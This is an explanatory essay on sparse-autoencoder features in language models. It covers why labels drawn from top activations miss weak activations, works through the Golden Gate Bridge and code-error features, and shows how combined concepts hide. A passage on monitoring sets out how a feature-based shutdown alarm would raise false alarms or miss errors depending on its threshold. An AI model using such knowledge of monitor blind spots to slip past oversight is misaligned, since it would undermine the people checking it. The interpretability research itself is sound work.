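# Feature explanations built from high activations, and what they miss at low activation

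## How features are found and explained from their strongest examples

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of their work is finding *features*, directions in the network's internal activity that they treat as single units of meaning, and naming each one, for example "Arabic script" or "errors in code". They usually choose the name by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Most features are also active, far more weakly, on many other inputs, and the name may not fit those. This matters to anyone who relies on the names, for instance to monitor a model for a particular feature or to trace how it computed an answer.

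### Why single neurons mix meanings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Many layers contain neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. In the simplest designs, any negative sum becomes zero, so a neuron's activation on a token is either zero or positive.

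Many neurons stand for more than one thing, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

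One likely cause is superposition. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, but most of those features are absent from any given input. The network can therefore represent each feature with its own combination of neurons and use the same neurons in many combinations. A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a strongly active feature leaves small traces along the directions of others, which researchers call interference.

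A neuron can come to have more than one meaning even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. It has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so ordinary training will tend to produce it.

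### Sparse autoencoders

If meanings lie along combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. The method behind most of the features in this literature is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few active features. Call the vector for one token **x**. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature *i*:

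fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

The product **w**ᵢ · **x** measures how far the token's vector points in the direction that the encoder has learned for this feature. The bias bᵢ is a fixed number that shifts the result, and when it is negative it acts as a hurdle. ReLU turns anything below zero into zero. The second half, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original vector:

**x̂** = **c** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

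Here **d**ᵢ is the feature's own direction in the network's activity and **c** is a constant vector. The rebuilt vector is thus a weighted sum of feature directions, and the activations are the weights. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The other term penalizes activation, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each activation is multiplied by the length ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its three SAEs had roughly 1 million,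 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features on average were active on any one token.

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. The SAE delivers a numbered direction, and people or other models supply the name afterwards.

The encoder formula also explains weak activations. For example, if a feature has a bias of −2, a text for which **w**ᵢ · **x** is 9 gives an activation of 7, and a text for which it is 2.3 gives 0.3. The second text need not contain the feature's concept, because loosely related content or interference from other features may be enough to raise **w**ᵢ · **x** above 2.

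### The activation distribution

Over a large body of text, a feature's activation is zero on nearly all tokens. Bricken and colleagues report that their features typically fire on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. Among the tokens on which a feature fires, low activations usually far outnumber high ones, and only a few come near the maximum.

A feature's top 20 examples can look very different from a firing picked at random. Bricken and colleagues drew the examples for their displays from 100 million tokens. A feature at the common end of their range fires about 100,000 times in that text, so its top 20 examples are 0.02 per cent of its firings. A feature at the rare end fires about 100 times, so its top 20 are a fifth of its firings. The more often a feature fires, the smaller the share its top examples cover. The top examples are also extreme, because they come from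 texts where everything that raises the weighted sum occurred together. A firing picked at random will most likely be weak, because weak firings are more common.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Two measures describe how well a label fits a feature. *Specificity* is how often the described concept is present when the feature is active. *Sensitivity* is how often the feature is active when the described concept is present. Suppose an alarm is labelled "detects smoke". In one year it sounds ten times, eight times because of smoke and twice because of steam, so its specificity for smoke is 80 per cent. Smoke is present sixteen times that year and the alarm sounds for eight of them, so its sensitivity is 50 per cent. If the alarm were loud for smoke and faint for steam, someone who recorded only the loudest soundings would find only smoke and think the label was perfect.

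(Medical statisticians use "specificity" for something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. The two measures here correspond to what statisticians call precision and recall.)

Bricken and colleagues measured the specificity and sensitivity of a feature that responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the model's training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. This specificity ranges from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where its activation is above 5. As for sensitivity, in a sample of Arabic text the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places.

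Arabic script is an easy case because a computer can recognise it from the characters. For more abstract features, Templeton and colleagues had another language model judge whether each activating text matched the feature's name, which measures specificity. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires texts about the concept that were chosen without using the feature.

### From activations to a sentence

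Nobody can name millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that does this for SAEs trained on two openly available models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The method runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE, recording where each feature fires and how strongly. For each feature, it selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens that contain at least one firing, marks the active tokens, and lists their activation strengths after each excerpt. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, is then asked to describe the common pattern in a sentence. One feature fired on phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and Llama described it as verbs and prepositions of directional movement, often a return or reversal.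 The process costs about $200 per million features. A separate scoring step tests how well the sentence predicts the feature's behaviour on new excerpts.

The wording of the prompt also has some influence on the explanation. Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer model for a short description, tell it not to list possible interpretations, and allow it to leave out examples that seem uninformative. These instructions are sensible for a label, but they favour describing one pattern over two, so the explanation may omit a group of weak activations with a separate meaning even when the sample included them.

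### The habit of looking at the top

The choice of excerpts shapes the result more directly, and for years researchers chose those with the highest activations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, established this approach for image networks. For each unit, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images, and discarded everything below it. They compared the remaining regions with a large set of images in which people had outlined objects, materials, textures and so on, and gave the unit the label whose outlines overlapped best. They validated the labels on the strongest responses too, by showing human raters 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted and asking whether the label described most of them.

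Later work replaced the fixed list of labels with free text but still relied on each neuron's strongest examples. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that writes a short phrase for each neuron of an image network. According to *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning method trained on the same data, MILAN learned from more than 50,000 descriptions by people who had looked at the 15 images that activated each neuron most.

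In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 and showed GPT-4 the five that activated a given neuron most strongly, fewer than one in ten thousand. When OpenAI announced the work, it released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and said that more than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8. It took such a score to mean that the explanation covers most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a weaker claim than covering the neuron's behaviour as a whole.

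There were good reasons to use the strongest examples. Five excerpts fit into a short, cheap prompt. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so a random sample would contain almost no activations to explain, and some selection is unavoidable. The strongest examples also tend to be the easiest to name. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up to the original study, defends the tight threshold for this reason, reporting that with a looser threshold or none, the units matched general concepts such as colours, textures and large regions, and their selectivity for particular things no longer showed. This is a fair reason to use a tight threshold for finding specific concepts, but it also implies that the units respond to more than their labels describe.

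Criticism of relying on high activations became explicit in 2023. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argued in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that methods descended from Network Dissection explain only exceptionally high activations and so give a partial view of a neuron. Bricken and colleagues made a similar criticism of their own group's earlier work, warning that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one examines their lower activations.

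### What newer pipelines show instead

Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into equal intervals and gave the explaining model, Claude 2, 49 examples. Ten came from the top interval, two came from each of twelve other intervals, and five were random text. The last ten showed the tokens that most strongly activate the feature in different contexts, to help the model identify cases where a word alone was not enough to activate it.

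Drawing the same number of examples from each equal-width interval of activation strength still over-represents strong firings, because the top interval may hold a few dozen firings and the lowest many thousands. Paulo and colleagues tried two alternatives. One draws at random from all of a feature's firings. The other ranks the firings by strength, splits the ranking into ten groups of equal size, and draws from each group. Both methods include weak activations roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

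The choice of examples can greatly change the wording of an explanation. Given the top examples of one feature, the explaining model described buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. Given examples from the whole activation range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature is tied as much to a string of letters as to an idea. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, had already reported in a July 2024 blog post that top examples yield narrow explanations, while samples from all examples yield explanations that work better on weaker activations.

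The post gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad. In the post's terms, its specificity is perfect because it is true of every firing, but its sensitivity is low because the word often occurs without the feature firing. The explanation "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, and its specificity is low because it misses every firing after "won't". Paulo and colleagues swap the terms, because they treat the explanation as the test and the feature's firing as the thing to detect. When they write that explanations from top examples have higher specificity and lower sensitivity, they mean that these explanations are better for ruling out texts where the feature is silent and worse for recognising texts where it fires, especially weakly.

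Sampling examples from a wider range of activations does not always improve the explanation. For another feature that Paulo and colleagues studied, the top examples showed a clear pattern of food descriptions, often of leftovers. When they sampled from the whole range, the explaining model missed this pattern and gave a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions, articles and quantity words. That explanation did little better than chance at distinguishing text that activates the feature from other text.

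## The Golden Gate Bridge feature at high and low activation

Weak activations can improve an explanation only if they have something in common with the strong ones. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked whether they do for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Critics then used the results for one of them, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to argue that its name fits only a small part of what it does.

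### Grading activations from 0 to 3

Templeton and colleagues chose features that were easy to describe. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, one to neuroscience and related research, one to popular tourist attractions, and one to transit infrastructure such as trains, ferries and tunnels. For each feature, they drew about 1,000 activations from the text on which they had trained the SAE. They then asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, to grade how well the feature's description fitted the text at that point. The rubric had four grades:

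- 3: The description cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature.
- 2: The description is only loosely related to that text, or it is related to the context nearby.
- 1: The description is related to the context but not to anything near the activating text, or the relation is only vague.
- 0: The description is completely irrelevant to the whole context, by the standard of ordinary internet text.

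An excerpt can score a 1 with only a loose connection to the feature. For the bridge feature, an excerpt about a holiday in California might get a 1 without mentioning any bridge. A 0 means Opus found no connection anywhere in the excerpt.

Opus judged strongly activating texts highly consistent with the descriptions of all four features. Its grades fell as activation weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones also included related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The "transit infrastructure" feature fired weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues offer this as an example of weak activations keeping some connection to the core concept, and one can see how a hole through a part resembles a tunnel. But someone who knew only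 that label would not expect the feature to fire there.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that four features picked for their clear meanings cannot represent millions. They also graded randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons from the previous layer, but that comparison does not establish how specific the features are at low activation. A language model did the grading, although the researchers checked some of its grades by hand.

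The grades also measure only specificity. A basic check of sensitivity used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In every language shown, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

### Arabic script, where no grader is needed

An earlier measurement isn't subject to the doubts about using a language model as a judge. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues checked an Arabic-script feature by computer and found that its specificity fell from 98 per cent at high activation to 25 per cent where it was barely active.

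Of the tokens on which the feature activates very weakly, 25 per cent are in Arabic script, about 190 times the share in the text as a whole. Even a very weak activation is therefore good evidence that a token may be Arabic, but someone who marked every such token as Arabic would be wrong three times out of four. The weak activations are related to the concept, but they are too unreliable for a researcher to treat each one as a detection.

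### Five possible reasons for the decline

Templeton and colleagues suggest five reasons why specificity might fall as activation falls, but do not choose among them. Some other measurements in the two Anthropic studies are relevant to the choice.

Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. A sentence about an unnamed bridge in a foggy bay would then activate the feature weakly because the bridge might be the Golden Gate. Many weak activations would be reasonable guesses in this sense, but the activation on the through-hole instructions is harder to explain as an uncertain guess about trains.

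Alternatively, a feature may respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas. The bridge feature fits this account because it appears to activate weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. A Hebrew-script feature in the 2023 study also fits, since its weak activations include text in other non-Latin scripts. On this account, the label correctly describes what activates the feature strongly but is too narrow to cover what activates it weakly.

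The SAE may be the cause, because its design may not let it separate features cleanly. Bricken and colleagues have some evidence for this, gathered for a different purpose. They trained a second copy of their small model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it with the same settings, and looked for a matching Arabic-script feature. They found one whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91. At activations between 0 and 1, the lowest part of the range, the new feature was more specific than the original. The concept and the training data were the same, so at least part of the original feature's poor specificity at low activation seems to come from chance variation in training. Because both the model and the SAE were new, the comparison cannot show which of them that variation occurred in.

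Interference would be a problem in the model as well as in the SAE, because Sonnet itself would have trouble activating features on exactly the right examples. Templeton and colleagues found that the features closest in direction to the bridge feature included ones for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, while features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. Text about Alcatraz may therefore activate the bridge feature slightly just because the two directions are close. This makes interference hard to distinguish from a real response to related ideas, since both would produce weak activations on San Francisco landmarks.

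Finally, the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mostly at low activation. In the 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues tested a feature for DNA sequences against strings made up of the letters A, C, G and T. All ten of the random examples they drew from above an activation of 6 were DNA, but many examples at lower activations failed the test. They then looked at examples where the feature and the test disagreed. In all but two, the feature was indicating DNA, so its low score was mostly due to the test being too narrow. Some sequences had spaces between groups of letters, for example, and in one case the feature fired on a prefix that normally comes just before a sequence.

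If weak activations represent confidence or related ideas, the model may be using them, and an account that leaves them out is incomplete. If they come from interference or a poorly trained SAE, it may be reasonable to discard them. The five causes can also act together, in proportions that vary by feature.

### Counting activation instead of firings

Both Anthropic teams accept that their features are less specific at low activation, but they do not think this matters much. Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations affect the model's predictions more, so interpreting those correctly is most important. Templeton and colleagues make the same argument and add that they do not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful.

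If strong activations matter more, a measure of how well a label fits should give them more weight. Bricken and colleagues do this with an expected value plot, which they credit to earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues. In an ordinary histogram of a feature's activations, the height of each bar is the number of tokens in that range of strength. An expected value plot multiplies that number by the strength, so one token at an activation of 8 counts as much as sixteen tokens at 0.5. The plot gets its name because each bar shows how much one range contributes to the feature's average, or expected, activation.

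Colouring the bars by whether the concept is present shows how much of the feature's activation the label accounts for. The same information fits into a single number, the activation-weighted share:

W = Σ f(t) over tokens that match the label ÷ Σ f(t) over all tokens

Here f(t) is the feature's activation on token t. Bricken and colleagues report that most of the Arabic-script feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

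This measure relies on the assumption that a token's importance is proportional to the feature's activation on it. The assumption is nearly true for the model in the 2023 study, which has only one layer. Apart from a rescaling step, a feature in that model has a linear effect on the scores of possible next tokens, so doubling its activation roughly doubles the effect. In a larger model, later layers can amplify a feature's contribution, cancel it or leave it unused. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that for such models the claim rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments and is not conclusive. Activation strength is also an unreliable guide to which of several features matters. In one prompt that Templeton and colleagues worked through, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect.

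Templeton and colleagues also support their view of very weak activations by observing that rounding activations below some threshold to zero can make features more specific at the low end without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. They cite similar work on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, by Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*. Riggs and Brinkmann found that high activations were typically interpretable and the lowest were not. They removed the lowest activations and changed the sparsity penalty, which gave a more accurate reconstruction with fewer active features.

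This is a good reason to think that weak activations contribute little to the reconstruction, but a weaker reason to think that the model does not use them, because reconstruction error is squared and small contributions barely affect it. Suppose a reconstruction is otherwise perfect and the feature's direction has length 1. Deleting an activation of 8 then adds 64 to the squared error, while deleting one of 0.5 adds 0.25, so an activation 16 times as large has 256 times the effect on the error.

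### Objections to the name

The researcher Robert_AIZI had trained SAEs with his own team before Anthropic published its study. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he agrees that the feature corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge at very high activation, but he objects to naming the whole feature after that range. He argues that, by Opus's grades, the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge on the median text where it is active. He worries that the name gives people a false sense of security, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid", which reflects a real association but poorly describes what water usually does.

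Robert_AIZI estimates that the name fits fewer than 10 per cent of the feature's activations. He says he got this figure by looking at the published graph, so it is rough, but it is compatible with Anthropic's results. Since most activations are weak, a feature's name can fit its strongest activations very well even if the text at its median activation has nothing to do with the name.

He also thinks Anthropic's presentation of its features makes the problem easy to miss. The names and highlighted examples come from the top of the activation range. The experiments on the model's behaviour set features to as much as ten times their maximum, which he contrasts with setting them to a tenth of it. The feature browser shows samples from intervals of equal width without showing how many activations each interval contains. He suggests printing the percentage of the feature's activations that fall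 in that interval beside each sample.

Joel Burget had made a similar point two days after the study came out, in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which calls the features "leaky" at lower activation levels. They can activate on irrelevant text, or activate unexpectedly weakly on relevant text. Burget points out that a text needs little to earn a grade of 1, yet grades of 0 and 1 take up a large part of the plots. On this reading, the features can be trusted only above about 0.3 to 0.4 on the activation scale, which only a small fraction of activations reach. This is another estimate by eye, and nothing suggests that the same cut-off would suit other features.

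Weak activation on relevant text is the more awkward of Burget's two problems, because any cut-off that removed the weak activations on irrelevant text would remove these too. If all weak activations were on irrelevant text, researchers could safely discard them.

Another researcher, Joseph Bloom, replied to Burget that the plots might show messy information inside the model, from interference or other effects, rather than bad measurement. Bloom thought it would be valuable to find out which was true. He also suggested a thorough study of what happens when researchers remove low activations from an SAE after training.

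### A feature with 1,000 activations

Anthropic and its critics largely agree about what the bridge feature does but disagree about how to count it. A hypothetical feature with simple numbers shows how much the resulting counts can differ.

Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on 1,000 tokens. On 100 of them its activation is 8, and all 100 are about the bridge. On the other 900 its activation is 0.5, and only 50 are about the bridge.

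By a simple count, the feature's name fits 150 of 1,000 activations, or 15 per cent. The median activation is 0.5, and 850 of the 900 tokens at that strength have nothing to do with the name. Robert_AIZI objects to this kind of feature.

Weighting tokens by activation gives a different share. The strong activations add up to 100 × 8 = 800 and the weak ones to 900 × 0.5 = 450, for a total of 1,250. The tokens about the concept contribute 800 + 50 × 0.5 = 825, so the name fits 825 ÷ 1,250, or 66 per cent, of the feature's total activation.

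Even the weighted share can be low if there are enough weak activations. With 9,000 weak activations instead of 900, and the same proportion of them about the concept, it would drop to about 20 per cent. The strong activations, including the top examples, would not change.

Suppose someone uses the original feature as a detector and ignores activations below 4. The table compares this with counting every activation. Precision, or specificity, is the share of detections that are correct. Recall among firings is the share of the 150 activations about the concept that the detector keeps.

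| | No threshold | Threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct detections | 150 | 100 |
| False alarms | 850 | 0 |
| Missed activations about the concept | 0 | 50 |
| Precision | 15% | 100% |
| Recall among firings | 100% | 67% |

The threshold removes all the false alarms but loses a third of the correct detections. Lowering it again would recover the 50 missed cases and bring back 850 false alarms, or 17 for each case recovered. For uses where missing a case is worse than raising 17 false alarms, the unfiltered detector is the better choice, despite its precision of 15 per cent.

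### Steering a model and monitoring it

Robert_AIZI draws on this trade-off to distinguish two possible uses of a feature. One is steering, in which researchers set a feature's activation and see how the model's output changes. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the transit feature to five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

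What a feature does at low activation hardly matters for steering, because the researcher chooses a high strength. In the invented example, steering at ten times the maximum sets the feature to 80, and the experiment doesn't use the 900 tokens at 0.5. A successful steering experiment therefore supports the feature's name at high activation but leaves open whether the name fits at low activation.

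Someone monitoring a model can't choose how strongly its features activate. Robert_AIZI gives the example of a plan to shut down an AI system if its "code error" feature fires too often. He expects too many false alarms, because the feature fires on many things that are not code errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let some real errors through.

The code error feature is a good test of the argument because it performs well in other ways. Templeton and colleagues found that it fires on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When they set the feature to three times its maximum activation while the model was reading correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. With the feature at minus five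 times its maximum on code with a real bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

None of this measures how often the code error feature would raise a false alarm in ordinary use. It was not one of the four features whose activations Opus graded, and Robert_AIZI does not give a count for it. The bridge results make his claim about this feature plausible, but it still needs its own measurement. Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that the feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds. An alarm that relied on this feature alone could therefore miss some errors at any threshold.

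A later study shows that even features with very good explanations can fail to fire on text that should activate them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on newly generated texts that were meant to activate them. Eight of the features had interpretability scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, because the generated passages began with the text that should have activated the feature. If the other five results hold up, the table above misses this kind of failure, because its recall figures cover only tokens on which the feature fired at least weakly. No threshold can recover a case where the feature did not fire at all.

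In the comments on Robert_AIZI's post, a former co-author agreed that people should not interpret features by their maximum activations alone, but recommended using an activation-weighted percentage. The co-author also pointed out that a feature combining two concepts could be clear at high activation and unexplained at low activation. Robert_AIZI then suggested a compromise in which researchers interpreting a model would pretend that a feature switches on only at about half its maximum, and hide everything below that. In the invented example, half the maximum is 4, so the right-hand column of the table shows the effects of his proposal.

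The usefulness of such a display depends on how many activations it would still show. Up to 300 features are active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, and most of those activations may be weak. In his original post, Robert_AIZI asked Anthropic to measure how often a token has at least one feature above a given percentage of that feature's maximum activation. If many tokens have no feature above half its maximum, hiding the weak activations would leave those tokens with no explanation.

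## A feature that combines two concepts

Hiding a feature's weak activations loses information if they are more than noise. The co-author who replied to Robert_AIZI imagines such a case in a comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. In it, a "Feature 3453" is a linear combination of a Golden Gate Bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature, so its activation is a weighted sum of theirs. The comment gives no figures, but we can use a few invented ones to work out how much of such a feature its name would miss.

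### What the top examples leave out

Let g be the activation of the bridge feature and s the activation of the sentiment feature, each between 0 and 1. Feature 3453 gives the bridge five times as much weight as sentiment:

f = ReLU(10g + 2s)

Suppose that in 100,000 tokens, the bridge is present on 100 (g = 1), positive sentiment is present on 10,000 (s = 1), and both concepts are present on 10. Each variable is 0 on all other tokens. The feature's activation is then 12 on the 10 tokens with both concepts, 10 on the other 90 bridge tokens, and 2 on the other 9,990 positive tokens.

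The feature fires on 10,090 tokens, and only 1 per cent of them concern the bridge. These include the 100 strongest activations, so someone working from top examples would name the feature after the bridge. Bridge tokens account for 1,020 of the total activation of 21,000, or 4.9 per cent. Squaring each activation, which is closer to how the SAE's reconstruction error weights them, raises the bridge's share to 20.7 per cent (10,440 of 50,400).

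The label "the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment" would fit every activation of this feature, but a feature whose weak activations had nothing in common could have the same low shares. A low share suggests that the label is incomplete, but someone has to read the weakly activating texts to find out whether they have anything in common. Sometimes they do, as with one measured neuron that responds to snow at high activation and to dogs at lower activation.

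Sampling at random from all the firings would cause the opposite error. With 40 random excerpts, the number Paulo and colleagues give their explaining model, there is about a two in three chance that none is about the bridge. The model would then be given only cheerful text and would probably label the feature "positive sentiment". Equal-width intervals of activation, which Bricken and colleagues used, work better for this feature because activations of 2 and 10 fall into different intervals, so both get into the sample.

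### Sums and conjunctions

Feature 3453 as written has no bias. A negative bias changes which combinations of concepts can activate the feature:

| Concepts present | Tokens | Activation with no bias | With a bias of −3 | With a bias of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment only | 9,990 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge only | 90 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 12 | 9 | 2 |

With a bias of −3, positive sentiment alone cannot activate the feature, since 2 − 3 is below zero. The feature now fires only on the 100 bridge tokens, and the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits every firing. Sentiment still affects the activation, which is 9 on positive mentions of the bridge and 7 on neutral ones. It can also determine whether the feature fires in borderline cases. If neutral text about another landmark gives g = 0.2, the weighted sum is 2 and the feature does not fire, but if the same text has positive sentiment,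 the sum is 4 and the activation is 1.

With a bias of −10, a neutral mention of the bridge no longer activates the feature. The feature now fires only when both concepts are present, so it acts as a conjunction instead of a sum. For these weights, any bias from −10 down to just above −12 has this effect.

The top examples may not be enough to tell a sum from a conjunction. The ten strongest activations are the same ten positive mentions of the bridge whether the feature has no bias (the sum) or a bias of −10 (the conjunction). A researcher who saw only those might label both features "praise for the Golden Gate Bridge", which is right for the conjunction but badly wrong for the sum. Testing a neutral sentence about the bridge would distinguish them, because it activates the sum at 10 and the conjunction not at all.

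### Knowing the formula

Suppose a researcher avoids all these mistakes and learns the exact formula, f = ReLU(10g + 2s). The co-author argues that the researcher would understand the feature when the bridge feature is strongly active, but not when both inputs are low, because nobody has interpreted the bridge feature at low activation.

The formula shows where the explanation breaks down. Since s is between 0 and 1, g must be between (f − 2)/10 and f/10. An activation of 10 therefore means that g is between 0.8 and 1, and an activation of 2 means that it is between 0 and 0.2. Both ranges have the same width, but researchers have examined what the bridge feature responds to near its maximum, where "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a good description. If they have not also examined what it responds to near 0.2, then the word "bridge" in the explanation of Feature 3453 refers to something they have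 not identified.

An activation of 2 can come from full positive sentiment (s = 1), from a weakly active bridge feature (g = 0.2), or from half of each. If g is 0.2 on 900 further tokens with no positive sentiment, perhaps including some about Alcatraz, these make up about 8 per cent of the tokens where f is 2. Guessing "positive sentiment" would then usually be right. If there are 9,000 such tokens, which is plausible because weak activations can greatly outnumber strong ones, they make up 47 per cent, and the guess would be right only about half the time.

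The large weight on the bridge makes the problem worse. The bridge dominates the top examples because of this weight, which also multiplies g's low activations. A response of 0.2 from g to an unidentified kind of text adds as much to f as the strongest possible positive sentiment.

The co-author cares about this because features feed into later features, and tracing contributions through those connections relies on the explanation of each feature along the way. But this also means that a good account of the bridge feature at low activation would improve the explanation of every feature that takes it as an input.

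### Telling a second concept from interference

Weak activations can also arise when a feature has only one concept and other features interfere with it. To see how large this effect might be, write a token's vector as the sum of its active features, with each direction **d**ⱼ scaled to length 1:

**x** = Σⱼ aⱼ **d**ⱼ

Measuring this vector along the direction of feature i gives

**d**ᵢ · **x** = aᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼ (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ), where the sum leaves out j = i.

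The first term is the feature's true activation. Each other term is another feature's activation multiplied by the overlap between the two features' directions, which is zero only if they are exactly perpendicular.

The overlaps between random directions in a space of n dimensions average zero and have a typical size of 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so another feature with an activation of 5 adds or subtracts about 0.08. If 100 such features are active, their contributions partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of their number, to 10 × 5/64, or about 0.78. This is the standard deviation of the reading when the feature's own concept is absent.

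A feature with a bias of −2 would then fire by accident on about 520 tokens in 100,000, five times the number of bridge tokens in the example above. A bias of −3 would cut the accidental firings to about 6. This is the kind of nonlinear filtering that *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks, says interference requires. But a bias of −3 also removes any genuine response below 3.

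A researcher could distinguish a second concept from random interference in three ways. The 520 accidental firings would be on texts with no common subject, whereas every token on which Feature 3453 has an activation of 2 is positive, compared with 10 per cent of tokens in general. A histogram of the noise would fall smoothly from zero, and positive sentiment would add a bump at 2. Editing a neutral sentence to make it positive should raise the activation of Feature 3453 by 2 whatever the sentence is about, but would change the noise unpredictably.

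Another check is to compare Feature 3453's direction with the sentiment direction. If the bridge and sentiment directions are perpendicular, the overlap is 2/√104, or about 0.2. That is more than twelve times the typical overlap between random directions, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Trained networks do not arrange their features at random, so real overlaps are harder to interpret. Interference from neighbouring San Francisco features would repeatedly activate the bridge feature on related texts, and researchers using any of the tests above would count this as a second concept. To decide whether it matters to the model's computation, they would have to find out whether later layers use it or cancel it.

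### How the sparsity penalty combines concepts

A feature that combines concepts can reflect something the model itself computes. It can also be a product of SAE training, since both parts of the training loss can encourage combining concepts.

An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one feature for two concepts that often occur together. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with one feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The researcher Demian Till had suggested that SAEs might learn common combinations for this reason, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea.

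In one example, each input is either red or green and either a circle or a square, with all four pairs equally common. A small network trained on these inputs had only two dimensions for the four concepts. It put concepts that never occur together in opposite directions, so red might point east, green west, circle north and square south. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly learned the diagonals instead, giving one feature to red circles, another to green squares and so on. In one set of five training runs, only one run found any of the original concepts.

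Anders and colleagues admit that this setup is contrived. If the two concepts in a pair always have equal strength, the data contain only pairs, and one could fairly call the pairs the real features. The researchers therefore varied the two strengths independently, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. When they then had 75 per cent of the inputs contain a single concept, more SAEs found the original concepts, but not reliably.

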